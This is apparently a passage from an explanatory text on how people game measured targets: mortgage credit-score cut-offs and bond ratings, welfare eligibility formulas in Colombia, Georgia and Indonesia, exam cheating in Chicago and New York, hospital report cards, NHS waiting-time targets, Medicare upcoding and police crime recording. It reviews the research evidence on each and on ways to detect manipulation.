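It is unclear how much of this securitisation caused, for two reasons. First, Rajan and colleagues had no figures on how many loans each lender sold, so they compared years, and a lot else changed between 1997 and 2006. Second, Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, fitted default models to millions of American mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, including loans that lenders had kept. Private securitisation (outside the government-backed agencies) collapsed around 2008 and had not recovered, yet models fitted to one year's loans still did badly on other years' loans, whether they used logistic regression, the traditional method, or machine learning.

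Kiefer and Mayock think the reason is that a borrower's features at the start of a loan have no fixed relationship with later events, such as a fall in the home's value. Training on loans from good and bad years together generally made the logistic models more stable but did little for the machine-learning model. A model's failure alone is therefore weak evidence of gaming. Rajan and colleagues have stronger evidence, because the errors they found were worst where soft information should have mattered most, and interest rates converged in the same places.

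In *Securitization and Mortgage Default*, Elul (2015) compared privately securitised loans with similar loans that were not securitised. Among prime borrowers, whose credit is good, securitised adjustable-rate loans became delinquent at a 30 per cent higher rate. Among subprime borrowers, the group that Rajan and colleagues studied, Elul's baseline estimates show securitised loans defaulting less. This may still be consistent with Rajan and colleagues' theory, in which a lender decides how carefully to check an applicant before knowing whether the loan will sell. A lender that expects to sell most of its loans will check all of them less carefully, so the few it keeps will be no better than the rest.

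### The cut-off at 620

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) tried to test more cleanly whether securitisation made lenders careless, by comparing loans on either side of a FICO score of 620. Someone who scores 620 is hardly different from someone who scores 619. But according to Keys and colleagues, investors followed a rule of thumb that made them much more willing to buy loans at 620 and above. Loans at 620 should default slightly less than loans at 619, so they reasoned that if those loans defaulted more, the ease of selling them must have made lenders careless. Among poorly documented securitised loans, those just above 620 did default more than those just below.

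Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that lenders checked borrowers with credit scores above 620 less carefully, but dispute the reason. In 1995, Freddie Mac, one of the two large government-sponsored mortgage buyers, sent lenders a letter advising a basic review for scores above 660, a full review for scores between 620 and 660, and particular caution for scores below 620. Fannie Mae, the other, issued similar guidance, and the cut-offs went into the software that most lenders used. Neither company refused loans below 620, but both wanted lenders to examine them more closely.

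A rule like this can make sense. Suppose that checking an applicant costs 1 for every 100 lent, that a check catches half of those who would default, and that a defaulter repays nothing. Checking is then worthwhile only where more than 2 per cent of applicants would default. Just above that threshold, the lender checks everyone and about 1 per cent of its loans go bad, while just below it, the lender checks nobody and 2 per cent go bad. The default rate therefore doubles as applicants get slightly safer, even though the lender is right to stop checking.

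The two explanations imply different changes in the share of loans sold. Keys and colleagues could not measure this share in their main data, which contained only securitised loans. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also included loans lenders had kept. For loans made between 2003 and 2007 and small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from a base of 23.2 per cent, while the share sold fell by 0.6 points. Among larger loans, the share sold rose by an estimated 2 points, but Bubb and Kaufman saw no visible break in the plotted data.

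Keys and colleagues replied that this mixed two separate markets, one for loans that the government-sponsored companies might buy and another for loans that only private investors would. In *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, Bubb and Kaufman looked at samples that did not mix the two, and concluded that their results held. In particular, lenders kept using the cut-offs in 2008 and 2009, when the private market had shut down. Bubb and Kaufman also argued that the markets were not really separate, because 18 per cent of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times.

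Bubb and Kaufman seem to have the stronger argument, at least about 620. Their result leaves open whether securitisation made lenders less careful, but it shows that the jump at 620 cannot settle the question. On either account, lenders scrutinised applicants less once their scores reached a published cutoff.

*Bunching*, an unnatural pile-up of cases just on the favourable side of a cut-off, is a common sign of gaming, but the 620 case shows that it can have another cause. Among the larger loans, there were 1,530 at a score of 619 and 3,238 at 620 because lenders approved more people at 620. Scores in the population as a whole run smoothly through 620, with no sign that borrowers nudged theirs over the line.

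### Bonds built to reach a grade

Banks that turned mortgages into bonds needed good grades from rating agencies, which used statistical models to estimate losses. The banks pooled the loans and divided the claims on them into slices, with the lowest slice taking the first losses. The agencies graded each slice, with AAA as the best grade. Fitch, one of the agencies, described its default model in an October 2006 report. Rajan and colleagues point out that models of this kind relied on hard information.

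Suppose the model predicts that a $100 pool of loans would lose $20 in a severe recession. The top $80 can then be rated AAA. Investors pay more for AAA, so the bank wants that slice to be as large as possible. If it knows the model's inputs, it can look for loans that are riskier than they appear. When it swaps ordinary loans for ones with silent seconds (undisclosed second mortgages), the model still predicts a $20 loss. If the true figure is now $30, holders of the AAA slice will lose $10 in such a recession. The bank also has no reason to leave a margin of safety, because a slice that comfortably exceeds the AAA standard sells as the same AAA. Many securities will therefore barely qualify for their grade, and a modest error in the model can be enough to make them fail together.

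Banks structured each package of mortgages to produce as much AAA-rated debt as they could. They then combined lower slices from many packages into a new security, a *collateralised debt obligation*, and much of that was rated AAA as well. Suppose a bank pools ten low slices, each with a 10 per cent chance of becoming worthless, and sells the safer half of the pool as a separate bond. The bond's holders lose money only if at least six of the ten slices fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000. If a national fall in house prices would make all ten fail together, the chance is 1 in 10. When a rating model assumes independence, a bank can therefore choose slices that meet the model's requirements without making the bond safe.

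The models predicted far too few defaults. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's raised its model's default predictions for loans without documentation by about 60 per cent. An index based on the cost of insuring AAA subprime bonds against default had started to collapse in July and lost about 45 per cent in eight months. We can't tell deliberate design from honest error using these figures, because the fall in house prices would have hurt carefully chosen loan pools too.

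### Automated lending and newer data

By 2020, software was taking over more of the work of loan officers and appraisers. Kiefer and Mayock report that online lenders' share of American mortgages rose from 2 per cent in 2010 to 8 per cent in 2016, and that lenders increasingly added data from outside the credit bureaus. In 2016 and 2017, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began accepting some loans without a new appraisal, relying on an earlier one or on a computer's estimate. Regulators had required a full appraisal for home loans above 250,000 dollars, and in 2019 they raised that threshold to 400,000 dollars.

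This changes who can cheat and how easily. An appraiser may inflate a valuation to please a lender, and software that works from public records avoids that conflict of interest. But nobody visits the house, so the valuation also leaves out defects such as a leaking roof. Ease of manipulation matters as much for new data sources as for old ones. Someone can change how they use a phone much more easily than they can build ten years of credit history. A later section on training predictors to expect manipulation describes an experiment in Kenya that measured how people responded. Kiefer and Mayock did not test for manipulation, so the instability they found doesn't show how much manipulation online lenders face.

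Borrowers can also game the older credit file through the procedure for correcting it. Under American law, a credit bureau must investigate an entry that a consumer disputes, normally within 30 days, and delete the entry if it cannot verify it. A borrower who disputes a real late payment may therefore get it removed just because the lender did not answer in time. That is manipulation, but the same deletion makes the file more accurate when the entry was wrong. A bureau that tries to prevent false disputes by making all disputes harder will also leave more errors in the files of honest borrowers.

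## What happens when officials learn the formula that decides who gets welfare?

Governments in poorer countries often have no income records for the households they want to help, because most people work on farms or in informal jobs and pay no income tax. Many therefore use a *proxy means test*, which estimates how poor a household is from things an interviewer can see or ask about, such as the type of floor and toilet, the size of the family and whether there is a refrigerator. Statisticians choose the weight of each answer using a smaller survey that also measures income or spending. Interviewers then go door to door, a computer turns the answers into a score, and households on the poor side of a cut-off qualify.

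Governments almost always keep the formula's weights secret, as Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) note in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*. Colombia's government was unusual in telling local officials the weights a few years after the programme began.

### Colombia's Census of the Poor

From 1994, Colombian municipalities used a survey called SISBEN, or the Census of the Poor, to score households from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. After 2002 the score also determined who got housing improvements, food for the elderly and help with school costs. The central government supplied the questionnaire and scoring software, but each municipality chose when to interview people and processed the answers itself.

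The score adds up points for about 24 answers, so small changes to a few of them can make a family eligible. Suppose a family scores 50. If a clerk records three basic appliances instead of four, and an income per person of 10 per cent of the minimum wage instead of 30 per cent, the score falls by 3.1 points to 46.9 and the family qualifies.

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. In the early years, few people knew the weights, and many thought an interview was enough to qualify. The number of interviews rose around mayoral elections, most visibly before the 1997 election. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party's next candidate or run for another office later.

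Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, scores clustered at 47 and just below it, with a sharp drop in their number just above it. Camacho and Conover measured this drop at 0.02 in 1997, 0.87 in 1998 and 1.68 in 2001. The spikes in interviews at election time disappeared.

### How the bunching test works

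The *bunching test* compares the number of cases near a cut-off with the number expected if there were no cut-off. In this invented town, families with a score of 47 or less qualify.

| Score | Expected families | Actual families | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 45 | 210 | 230 | +20 |
| 46 | 220 | 270 | +50 |
| 47 | 230 | 320 | +90 |
| 48 | 240 | 140 | −100 |
| 49 | 250 | 210 | −40 |
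| 50 | 260 | 240 | −20 |
| 51 | 270 | 270 | 0 |

An analyst first counts the families at each score. The counts at 44 and 51 look undisturbed, so the analyst draws a straight line between them, rising by 10 families per point, to get the expected counts at the scores in between. Real studies fit a curve through many more scores, or use scores from before anyone had a reason to manipulate them.

The analyst then subtracts the expected counts from the actual ones and finds 160 more families than expected at scores of 45 to 47 and 160 fewer at 48 to 50. This suggests that about 160 families crossed the cut-off, or 21 per cent of the 750 expected just above it.

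Chance can also produce gaps. A count expected to be 240 typically varies by about 15, the square root of 240, so chance does not explain a shortfall of 100. In a village one-twentieth of the size, chance might well explain finding 7 families instead of the expected 12.

The analyst also has to rule out innocent causes. Camacho and Conover counted how many combinations of answers produce each score and found no jump at 47. They also found no drop at 47 in scores they calculated from separate national surveys in 1997 and 2003, which makes Colombia's 1999 recession an unlikely cause. Better targeting of poor neighbourhoods is unlikely too, because the mix of neighbourhoods officials visited barely changed, and better targeting would have shifted scores generally rather than at one point. The explanation for the jump in American mortgages at a credit score of 620 doesn't work here either. Lenders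 there approved more people above the line, whereas the Colombian records include the families who failed to qualify.

About 90 of the 320 families at 47 shouldn't be there, but the test can't identify them or show whether the families lied, the interviewers helped them, or a clerk edited the file afterwards. The test can also miss manipulation that lowers scores further than necessary. If a clerk gives a score of 31 to families from all over the range, there will be no pile-up next to 47 and perhaps no visible gap above it.

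### Who changed the scores

To find out who was responsible, Camacho and Conover recalculated each score from the individual answers. Most matched the score on file, so officials had rarely just typed in a new total. But four municipalities in one region had recorded whole-number scores that the formula cannot produce, all below the cut-off.

They also looked for families in the same municipality and month with nearly identical answers, and flagged about 415,000 people. Ninety-seven per cent of them scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey, and 91 per cent were interviewed after 1997. One municipality claimed to have interviewed about 45,000 people in a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, yet all scored 31, with the same schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk had handled every file,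 so the families are very unlikely to have arranged the matching answers themselves.

In the published version of their article, Camacho and Conover (2011) call the sudden pile-up at the cut-off corrupt behaviour. The copied answers are strong evidence of this in some places. But Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that 3 million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, and the people with copied answers are only about one-seventh of that number. For most of the others, the evidence against officials comes from timing and elections.

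The pile-up was larger before elections in which politicians had reason to expect a close race. When the winner's margin in the previous mayoral election was 18 percentage points narrower, the drop at 47 was larger by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the drop typically varied. Camacho and Conover found no such link when they measured the drop earlier in the election year or in the year before. This pattern is consistent with mayors trading scores for votes, although the samples differ: the main estimate uses only 132 observations, and the comparisons use more than 400. The pile-up was also slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or more newspaper readers, where cheating was presumably riskier.

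Three million people is about a third of the number who should have qualified, according to household surveys. Camacho and Conover estimate that the manipulation cost about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. They acknowledge that it may have done some good if it helped poor people whom the formula had misjudged. But if officials chose people for their political connections, the money probably went to the wrong families.

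In 2003 Colombia began a second census with a new questionnaire and a new formula, which it kept secret. It also restricted interviews and new benefits before elections in certain municipalities. Hiding the formula makes it harder for an official to aim for a score just below the cut-off, but a family can still guess that it should appear to own less. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study that found individuals manipulating the second census too.

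### Households that ask for a second interview

In the country of Georgia, families did much of the manipulation themselves. The Targeted Social Assistance programme pays households a monthly benefit that falls in steps as their score rises. Under the rates from January 2019, a family of four just below a score of 65,000 received 120 lari a month more than one just above it. The difference was only 40 lari at each of the two cut-offs just below that one. The poor households studied in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) had an average income of 288 lari, or about 100 dollars.

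A household that disagreed with its score could ask for another interview after a year. McConnell and Millán-Quijano had the first and final scores and the reason for each new interview. The first scores were distributed smoothly across every cut-off, but the final scores bunched below one of them, 65,000. About 10 per cent of households just below 65,000 had asked for another interview, compared with about 30 per cent of those just above. The share of households with new interviews started by the agency did not jump at that cut-off.

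The first scores can also be used to check the bunching test. A curve fitted only to the final scores implies that 13.3 per cent of households were missing just above the cut-off. Using the first scores as the expected numbers gives 11.4 per cent. McConnell and Millán-Quijano also estimated directly how many households had crossed the cut-off after asking for an interview, and got 11.7 per cent.

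Households that asked to be interviewed again were more likely to stop reporting livestock than those the agency had chosen to re-interview. Their land and the quality of their houses, which are harder to hide, did not change. The data don't show whether a family had sold its cow or moved it to a neighbour's field before the inspector came.

McConnell and Millán-Quijano treat every request for an interview as an attempt at manipulation, which is probably too harsh. Every proxy means test produces errors, and a family just above a cut-off has the most to gain from correcting one. If the errors are random, a second score will be lower than the first about half the time, even if nobody lies. Roughly 45 per cent of requests succeeded. Some of the bunching may therefore come from honest appeals, although random error alone wouldn't explain the missing livestock.

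They estimate that manipulation cost the government about 109,000 lari a month, equal to 25 per cent of what it originally paid households scoring between 65,000 and 70,000. This may be too high, although they call it a lower bound, because it implies that each successful household gained about 263 lari a month, roughly twice what a household of average size would get by scoring just below 65,000.

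Abolishing second interviews would leave poor families with no way to correct a real error. McConnell and Millán-Quijano would rather replace the large step in benefits with many small ones, so that a family gains little by changing its score slightly. The flatter lending rule described earlier follows the same reasoning.

### A question about televisions

People say that Indonesian households sometimes hide a television or motorcycle under a sheet when they see an interviewer coming. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a proxy means test changes what people say they own and what they buy. In 2015 Indonesia's government interviewed 25 million households for its census of the poor. Interviewers in randomly chosen provinces asked whether the household had a flat-screen television, and those in the other provinces asked how many rooms the house had. A second random draw determined whether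 they also asked about mobile-phone SIM cards or about the toilet.

Six months later, a separate national survey asked about all of these things. The government did not use it to decide who got benefits, but households in provinces where the census had asked about televisions were still 1.7 percentage points less likely to say they had one. About 11 per cent of all households reported owning a television, so this was a fall of about 15 per cent. An earlier working paper with the same title (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) put the fall at 16 per cent.

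Television sales did not fall in those provinces. Sales would have had to drop by 61 per cent to reduce ownership by 15 per cent in six months, and Banerjee and colleagues conclude that at least 96 per cent of the effect came from people changing what they said. The difference between provinces had disappeared by the following year.

The questions about rooms, toilets and SIM cards had no detectable effect. An interviewer can see the rooms and the toilet, and nearly everyone has a phone. A television is easier to hide and suggests wealth. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that, if the formula had included all four items, denying a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by about 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the others. The formula used none of the new questions, and households didn't know what was in it, but they seem to have guessed well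 which item would have mattered most.

One positive result out of four, which disappeared within a year, is limited evidence. The result was also weaker without statistical adjustments for earlier differences between districts. The experiment could not measure lying in the census itself, because answers to the television question came from only half the provinces. But if the effect is real, it is a problem for statisticians, who use surveys like this one to measure poverty and to choose the weights in proxy means tests. Such a survey should produce accurate data because no benefits depend on it, but people seem to have adjusted their answers anyway.

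### Why more questions can make things worse

Indonesia's test uses 34 household traits, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this complexity may be one reason people don't change what they buy. The charity GiveDirectly, by contrast, originally chose recipients by whether they had a thatched roof, which gave families who knew the rule a clear reason to put off buying a metal one. With 34 traits and secret weights, it's hard for a family to know how giving up any one of them would affect its chances of getting aid.

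Paul Niehaus and co-authors argue in *Targeting with Agents* (2013) that adding indicators of poverty to an eligibility test can worsen targeting when the officials who apply it are corruptible. More indicators help honest officials separate poor families from richer ones, but they also make the formula harder to enforce.

If an official takes a bribe to approve a family that shouldn't qualify, an auditor can catch it under the thatched-roof rule by driving past the house. Under Colombia's formula, the auditor would have to repeat an interview of about 24 questions, and might find only that the family has four appliances instead of three and earns a little more than the form says. An honest interviewer could have made either mistake. A government that trusts its officials more than its applicants can therefore use a long questionnaire, while one with corrupt officials may do better with a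 few traits that anyone can check.

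## What happens when schools, hospitals and police supply the data they are judged by?

A school that marks its own exams or a hospital that measures its own waiting times keeps the record by which others will judge it, whereas a welfare clerk who lowers a family's score is changing a record about somebody else. Improving the school's or hospital's record may take staff almost no effort, and often no outsider is present when they do it.

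### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

In the 1990s, children in Chicago's public schools took a multiple-choice test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, every May. School staff collected the answer sheets and "cleaned" them, erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, before sending them to the district. Anyone doing this could easily correct a few answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for signs of such tampering in the answers of children in grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000. Their data covered more than 40,000 classrooms, counting each year separately.

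Their detector combined two signals. One was a gain in test scores that vanished the next year, since children keep what they have learned but not what a teacher has filled in for them. For each class, Jacob and Levitt computed

g² + (1 − h)²,

where g is the rank of the class's gain this year, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and h is the rank of the same children's gain the year after. An ordinary class with g = h = 0.5 gets 0.5. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.5, which gives 1.15. A class that ranks 0.95 and then 0.05 gets 1.81.

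The other signal was odd patterns of answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each child was to choose each answer, given the child's background and scores in other years. They looked for improbable blocks of identical answers, classes whose answers agreed too closely overall, and agreement concentrated on a few questions. They also looked for children who missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

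Either signal can arise by chance, so the estimate depends on how often they occur together. In most classrooms, odd answers had little relation to vanishing gains, but vanishing gains were much more common in the classrooms with the oddest answers. As an invented example, suppose the trend in ordinary classrooms predicts vanishing gains in 7 of the 100 most suspicious ones, but 30 have them. The method attributes the extra 23 to cheating. Jacob and Levitt concluded that staff in 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms cheated on at least one test each year.

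The true figure is probably higher, because the detector missed many cases in tests. When Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets by correcting six answers for half of a class, it caught fewer than 60 per cent of cases. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class, it caught 4 per cent. It rarely flagged good teaching as cheating, picking out only 2 per cent of simulated classes in which half the children had honestly got six more answers right.

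Cheating also depended on incentives. From 1996 the district put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached the national standard in reading, and it soon began holding back children in certain grades who failed the test. Cheating then rose in low-scoring classrooms but did not change significantly in high-scoring ones. It was about 65 per cent less likely in classrooms that mixed two grades, where a cheating teacher would have had to correct answers on two different tests.

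In 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's schools, invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to choose classrooms for a retest, which they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). The next year's scores did not exist yet, so they had to choose using only the score gains so far and the patterns of answers. District staff gave a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original and guarded the answer sheets closely.

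| Classrooms | Reading gain since 2001, first test | Reading gain since 2001, retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| No large gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

As with Connecticut's traffic deaths, some of the fall after such large gains could be luck. In maths, the two groups with large gains started almost level, at 30.0 and 28.8 points. The suspected cheaters lost 10.7 points on the retest and the others lost 3.3, so luck might explain about a third of the suspected cheaters' fall. The retest is good evidence that the detector works on extreme cases, but weaker evidence about whether 4 to 5 per cent is the right total.

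The district investigated 29 classrooms. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous ten years in which it had disciplined anyone for cheating on this test.

### Exam marks in New York

In the period studied, high school students in New York State generally needed to score 65 out of 100 on Regents exams in five core subjects to earn a standard diploma. Until 2012, teachers at the student's own school marked the exams. In maths and science, the rules required a second marking of papers that scored from 60 to 64, but not of those that scored 65. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

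In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) used a bunching test like the one for Colombia's welfare scores. They estimate that between 2004 and 2010, teachers in New York City raised about 44 per cent of the core exam scores that would have fallen just short of a cut-off, or 6 per cent of all core exams. Students could hardly have aimed for the cut-off of 65, because only the markers had the chart that converted raw points into a final score. The distribution of the extra scores also points to the markers. One more point on an English essay typically added four points to the final score, and the extra English scores ran from 65 to about 68. In maths and science, where markers could add smaller amounts, the extra scores were almost entirely at the cut-off.

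Unlike in Chicago, formal pressure doesn't seem to have caused teachers to raise scores. They raised 60 per cent of near-miss scores in 2001 and 2002, before the main school accountability systems began, and 42 per cent in 2008 to 2010, when those systems were in force. Schools with bad official grades raised scores about as often as schools with good ones. In a randomised experiment that tied staff bonuses partly to exam results, schools offered the bonus raised slightly fewer scores than the others.

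Dee and colleagues think teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. They reach this view largely by ruling out other motives, but some evidence supports it more directly. Among students who had narrowly missed the mark, those with bad behaviour records were less likely to get the extra points, which suggests that markers used what they knew about individuals. Manipulation also seems to have been a habit of particular groups of teachers, since past manipulation hardly predicted later manipulation where a school's staff in a subject had completely changed.

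Raising a student's score increased their chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but reduced their chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10 points. Some students would presumably have otherwise retaken the exam and learned the material properly, and without that knowledge they struggled in harder courses.

Newspapers exposed the pattern in February 2011. That May the state banned schools from re-marking papers that scored just below the cut-off. In 2012 some schools joined a pilot scheme in which teachers from other schools marked the papers at central sites. The table gives the share of near-miss scores that teachers raised to a pass at the 65 cut-off.

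| Schools | June 2010 | June 2011, after the ban | June 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the 2012 pilot | 73.2% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Not in the pilot | 62.4% | 13.0% | 12.3% |

By June 2013 all the city's high schools used central marking, and the manipulation had disappeared. Since the ban came first, nobody knows whether central marking alone would have stopped the manipulation.

### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

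Hospitals can improve their figures without altering any record by choosing whom they treat. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, because otherwise the surgeons who took the hardest cases would have looked the worst. But a surgeon can see things the database leaves out, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is.

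Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients who each have a 1 per cent risk of dying and 10 frail patients who each have an 11 per cent risk. About 2 per cent will die. If the risk adjustment doesn't account for frailty and the surgeon turns the frail patients away, the published death rate falls to 1 per cent, even though the surgeon is no better at operating.

Earlier studies credited New York's report cards on bypass surgery with dramatic improvements, but they looked mainly at patients who had the operation. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared bypass patients with heart-attack patients, whom hospitals can hardly select because they arrive as emergencies. It measured illness by patients' hospital costs and days in hospital during the previous year. After report cards began in New York and Pennsylvania, bypass patients there were between 3.7 and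 5.3 per cent less ill than the trend in other states would predict, but heart-attack patients were not.

Dranove and colleagues then followed elderly heart-attack patients whether or not they had surgery. In the two states, more of these patients had bypasses, but the increase was only among those who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery with a balloon, and their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Deaths among sicker patients clearly increased under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, but not under the other.

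The report cards probably did some good too. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, as one would expect if the figures helped them find better care. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that the policy did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Only two states had report cards of this kind, so other events there could have affected the results. The harm to sicker patients also appears, however, when the two states are compared only with three nearby ones. The data end in 1994, too early to show whether publication eventually made surgeons better.

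### Waiting times in England

From 2001 the English Department of Health gave each public health care organisation a star rating based on about 50 targets, a few of which mattered most. Managers of those that did badly faced public embarrassment and might lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet production targets.

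The reported results were impressive. In 2002, 23 per cent of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did. Ambulance services were meant to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some managed only 40 per cent. By the end of the first year in which the target was a key part of the ratings, the worst service managed nearly 70 per cent. In March 2003, almost nobody waiting for a planned admission in England had waited over a year. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 per cent of those waiting had done so.

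Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had falsely "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. On a graph, accurate response times tail off gradually, while the altered ones show a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it. Services also had some freedom over which calls they classed as life-threatening, and the share they classed this way ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50.

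Other tactics involved no false entries but changed the care patients received. Some hospitals left patients queuing in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours. Staff met a target for moving patients from a trolley to a bed by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff while the government was measuring performance. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. An audit of the waiting times would have found nothing wrong, because new patients were seen faster, but at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result of the cancellations and delays.

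Bevan and Hood don't estimate how much of the progress was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the data, but patient surveys give some idea. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital organisations officially saw 90 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later, the official figure was 96 per cent and the patients' figure was 77 per cent. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but they had no rating to protect. Their figure rose by 8 points, so waits probably got shorter, though by less than the official figures suggest.

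The improvement in planned admissions is also hard to dismiss. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 organisations in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 but deliberate misreporting at only three. These problems are serious, but they probably don't explain the whole difference between England and its neighbours.

### Insurers who record more illness

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays private insurers to cover about half of its members through Medicare Advantage. If it paid the same amount for every member, insurers would try to avoid sick people. Medicare therefore predicts each member's cost from age, sex and the diagnoses recorded in the previous year. It expresses this prediction as a risk score, with 1 for an average member, and pays insurers in proportion to the score.

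Suppose Medicare pays an insurer 12,000 dollars for a patient with a risk score of 1 (the numbers in this example are invented). A woman's age and sex contribute 0.5 to her score and her diabetes 0.2, so the insurer gets 0.7 × 12,000 = 8,400 dollars. The insurer then sends a nurse to her home, who finds signs of narrowed arteries in her legs. If that diagnosis adds 0.3, her score rises to 1 and the insurer gets 12,000 dollars, whether or not anybody treats her arteries.

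*Upcoding* means recording patients as sicker than they are, or sicker than others would record them. The nurse may be right about the arteries. But Medicare estimated the value of each diagnosis from its traditional programme. Doctors there have less reason to write down every condition, so the diagnoses they do record are probably more serious, on average, than those an insurer went looking for.

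The two programmes' average scores can't be compared directly, because different people join them. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, instead tracked the average score of everyone on Medicare in a local area. That average should stay the same when people move between programmes, if both score them the same way. But if private insurers record scores 10 per cent higher for the same people, and their share of members rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the area's average rises from 1.02 to 1.04. They estimated from such changes that private plans produced scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. The difference was larger where insurers and doctors belonged to the same organisation.

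Since 2019 the law has required Medicare to cut all private plans' scores by at least 5.9 per cent, and Medicare has applied the minimum. In the example, this reduces the payment for a score of 1 from 12,000 to 11,292 dollars, still well above the original 8,400. Like the lender's corrected intercept, the cut penalises those who exaggerate least, because an insurer that never sent the nurse now receives about 7,904 dollars instead of 8,400.

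Between 2024 and 2026 Medicare also phased in a new version of the predictor, which gives no weight to several diagnoses that private plans recorded unusually often. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated in March 2025 that differences in coding would still cost about 40 billion dollars that year, even after the 5.9 per cent cut.

Auditors can check whether a patient's medical notes support a diagnosis. In May 2025 Medicare announced that it would audit every eligible private contract each year, instead of a small sample. In September a federal court in Texas struck down the 2023 rule that set out how Medicare would project the errors found in a sample onto a whole contract. Without that rule, an insurer might have to repay only the errors that auditors find. Audits also cannot correct for a true diagnosis that a doctor in traditional Medicare would not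 have written down. A January 2026 proposal would go further than audits by ignoring diagnoses that insurers add from a review of old notes and cannot link to a visit.

### Crimes that police did not record

Police officers influence the crime figures when they decide what to write down. If a woman says her phone disappeared in a pub, an officer can record it as theft or as lost property. A force can also cancel a recorded crime if it decides no crime took place.

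Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (2014), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, compared the crimes people reported with those that forces recorded. Its report, *Crime-recording: Making the Victim Count*, estimated that forces had failed to record 19 per cent of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The unrecorded share was 26 per cent for sexual offences and 33 per cent for violence. Forces had also cancelled some crime records, and about one in five of the cancellations the inspectorate reviewed were wrong.

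A parliamentary committee's report from the same year, *Caught Red-Handed*, blamed numerical targets. The inspectors found some pressure from targets but put more weight on workload and poor supervision. The effects of targets and workload are hard to separate because leaving out a crime both improves the figures and saves an officer work. Errors in one direction usually suggest gaming, but an overworked officer with no interest in the statistics would make the same errors.

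In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew its mark of quality from the recorded crime figures. The inspectorate then checked police forces one by one, and later inspections found them recording about 92 per cent of reported crimes. Recorded violence rose steeply as recording improved, but the national survey that asks households about crimes they have suffered showed no matching rise. Chicago's larceny figures had risen for the same reason when Orlando Wilson reformed the city's police records.

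### Separating the supplier from the reward

New York had teachers from other schools mark the exams. They had nothing to gain from the results because the students weren't their own, and the manipulation almost disappeared. Exam papers are easy to send elsewhere for marking, but having outsiders record hospital waiting times or calls to the police is much harder.

An audit leaves the supplier in charge of the record but adds a risk of getting caught, which may be small. Chicago had about 1,000 classrooms in each grade and retested roughly 100 classrooms a year. If 4 or 5 per cent of classrooms cheat, 100 random retests will reach four or five that cheat. Jacob and Levitt's detector could direct the retests to far more likely cases, but a detector finds only the kinds of cheating its designers thought of. In 2002 the district also retested four classrooms because of anonymous accusations,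 and the detector would have selected none of them. Some retests should therefore stay random, because they can reveal cheating methods nobody anticipated. They also show how far an honest class's score normally drops, which an investigator needs to know before accusing anyone.

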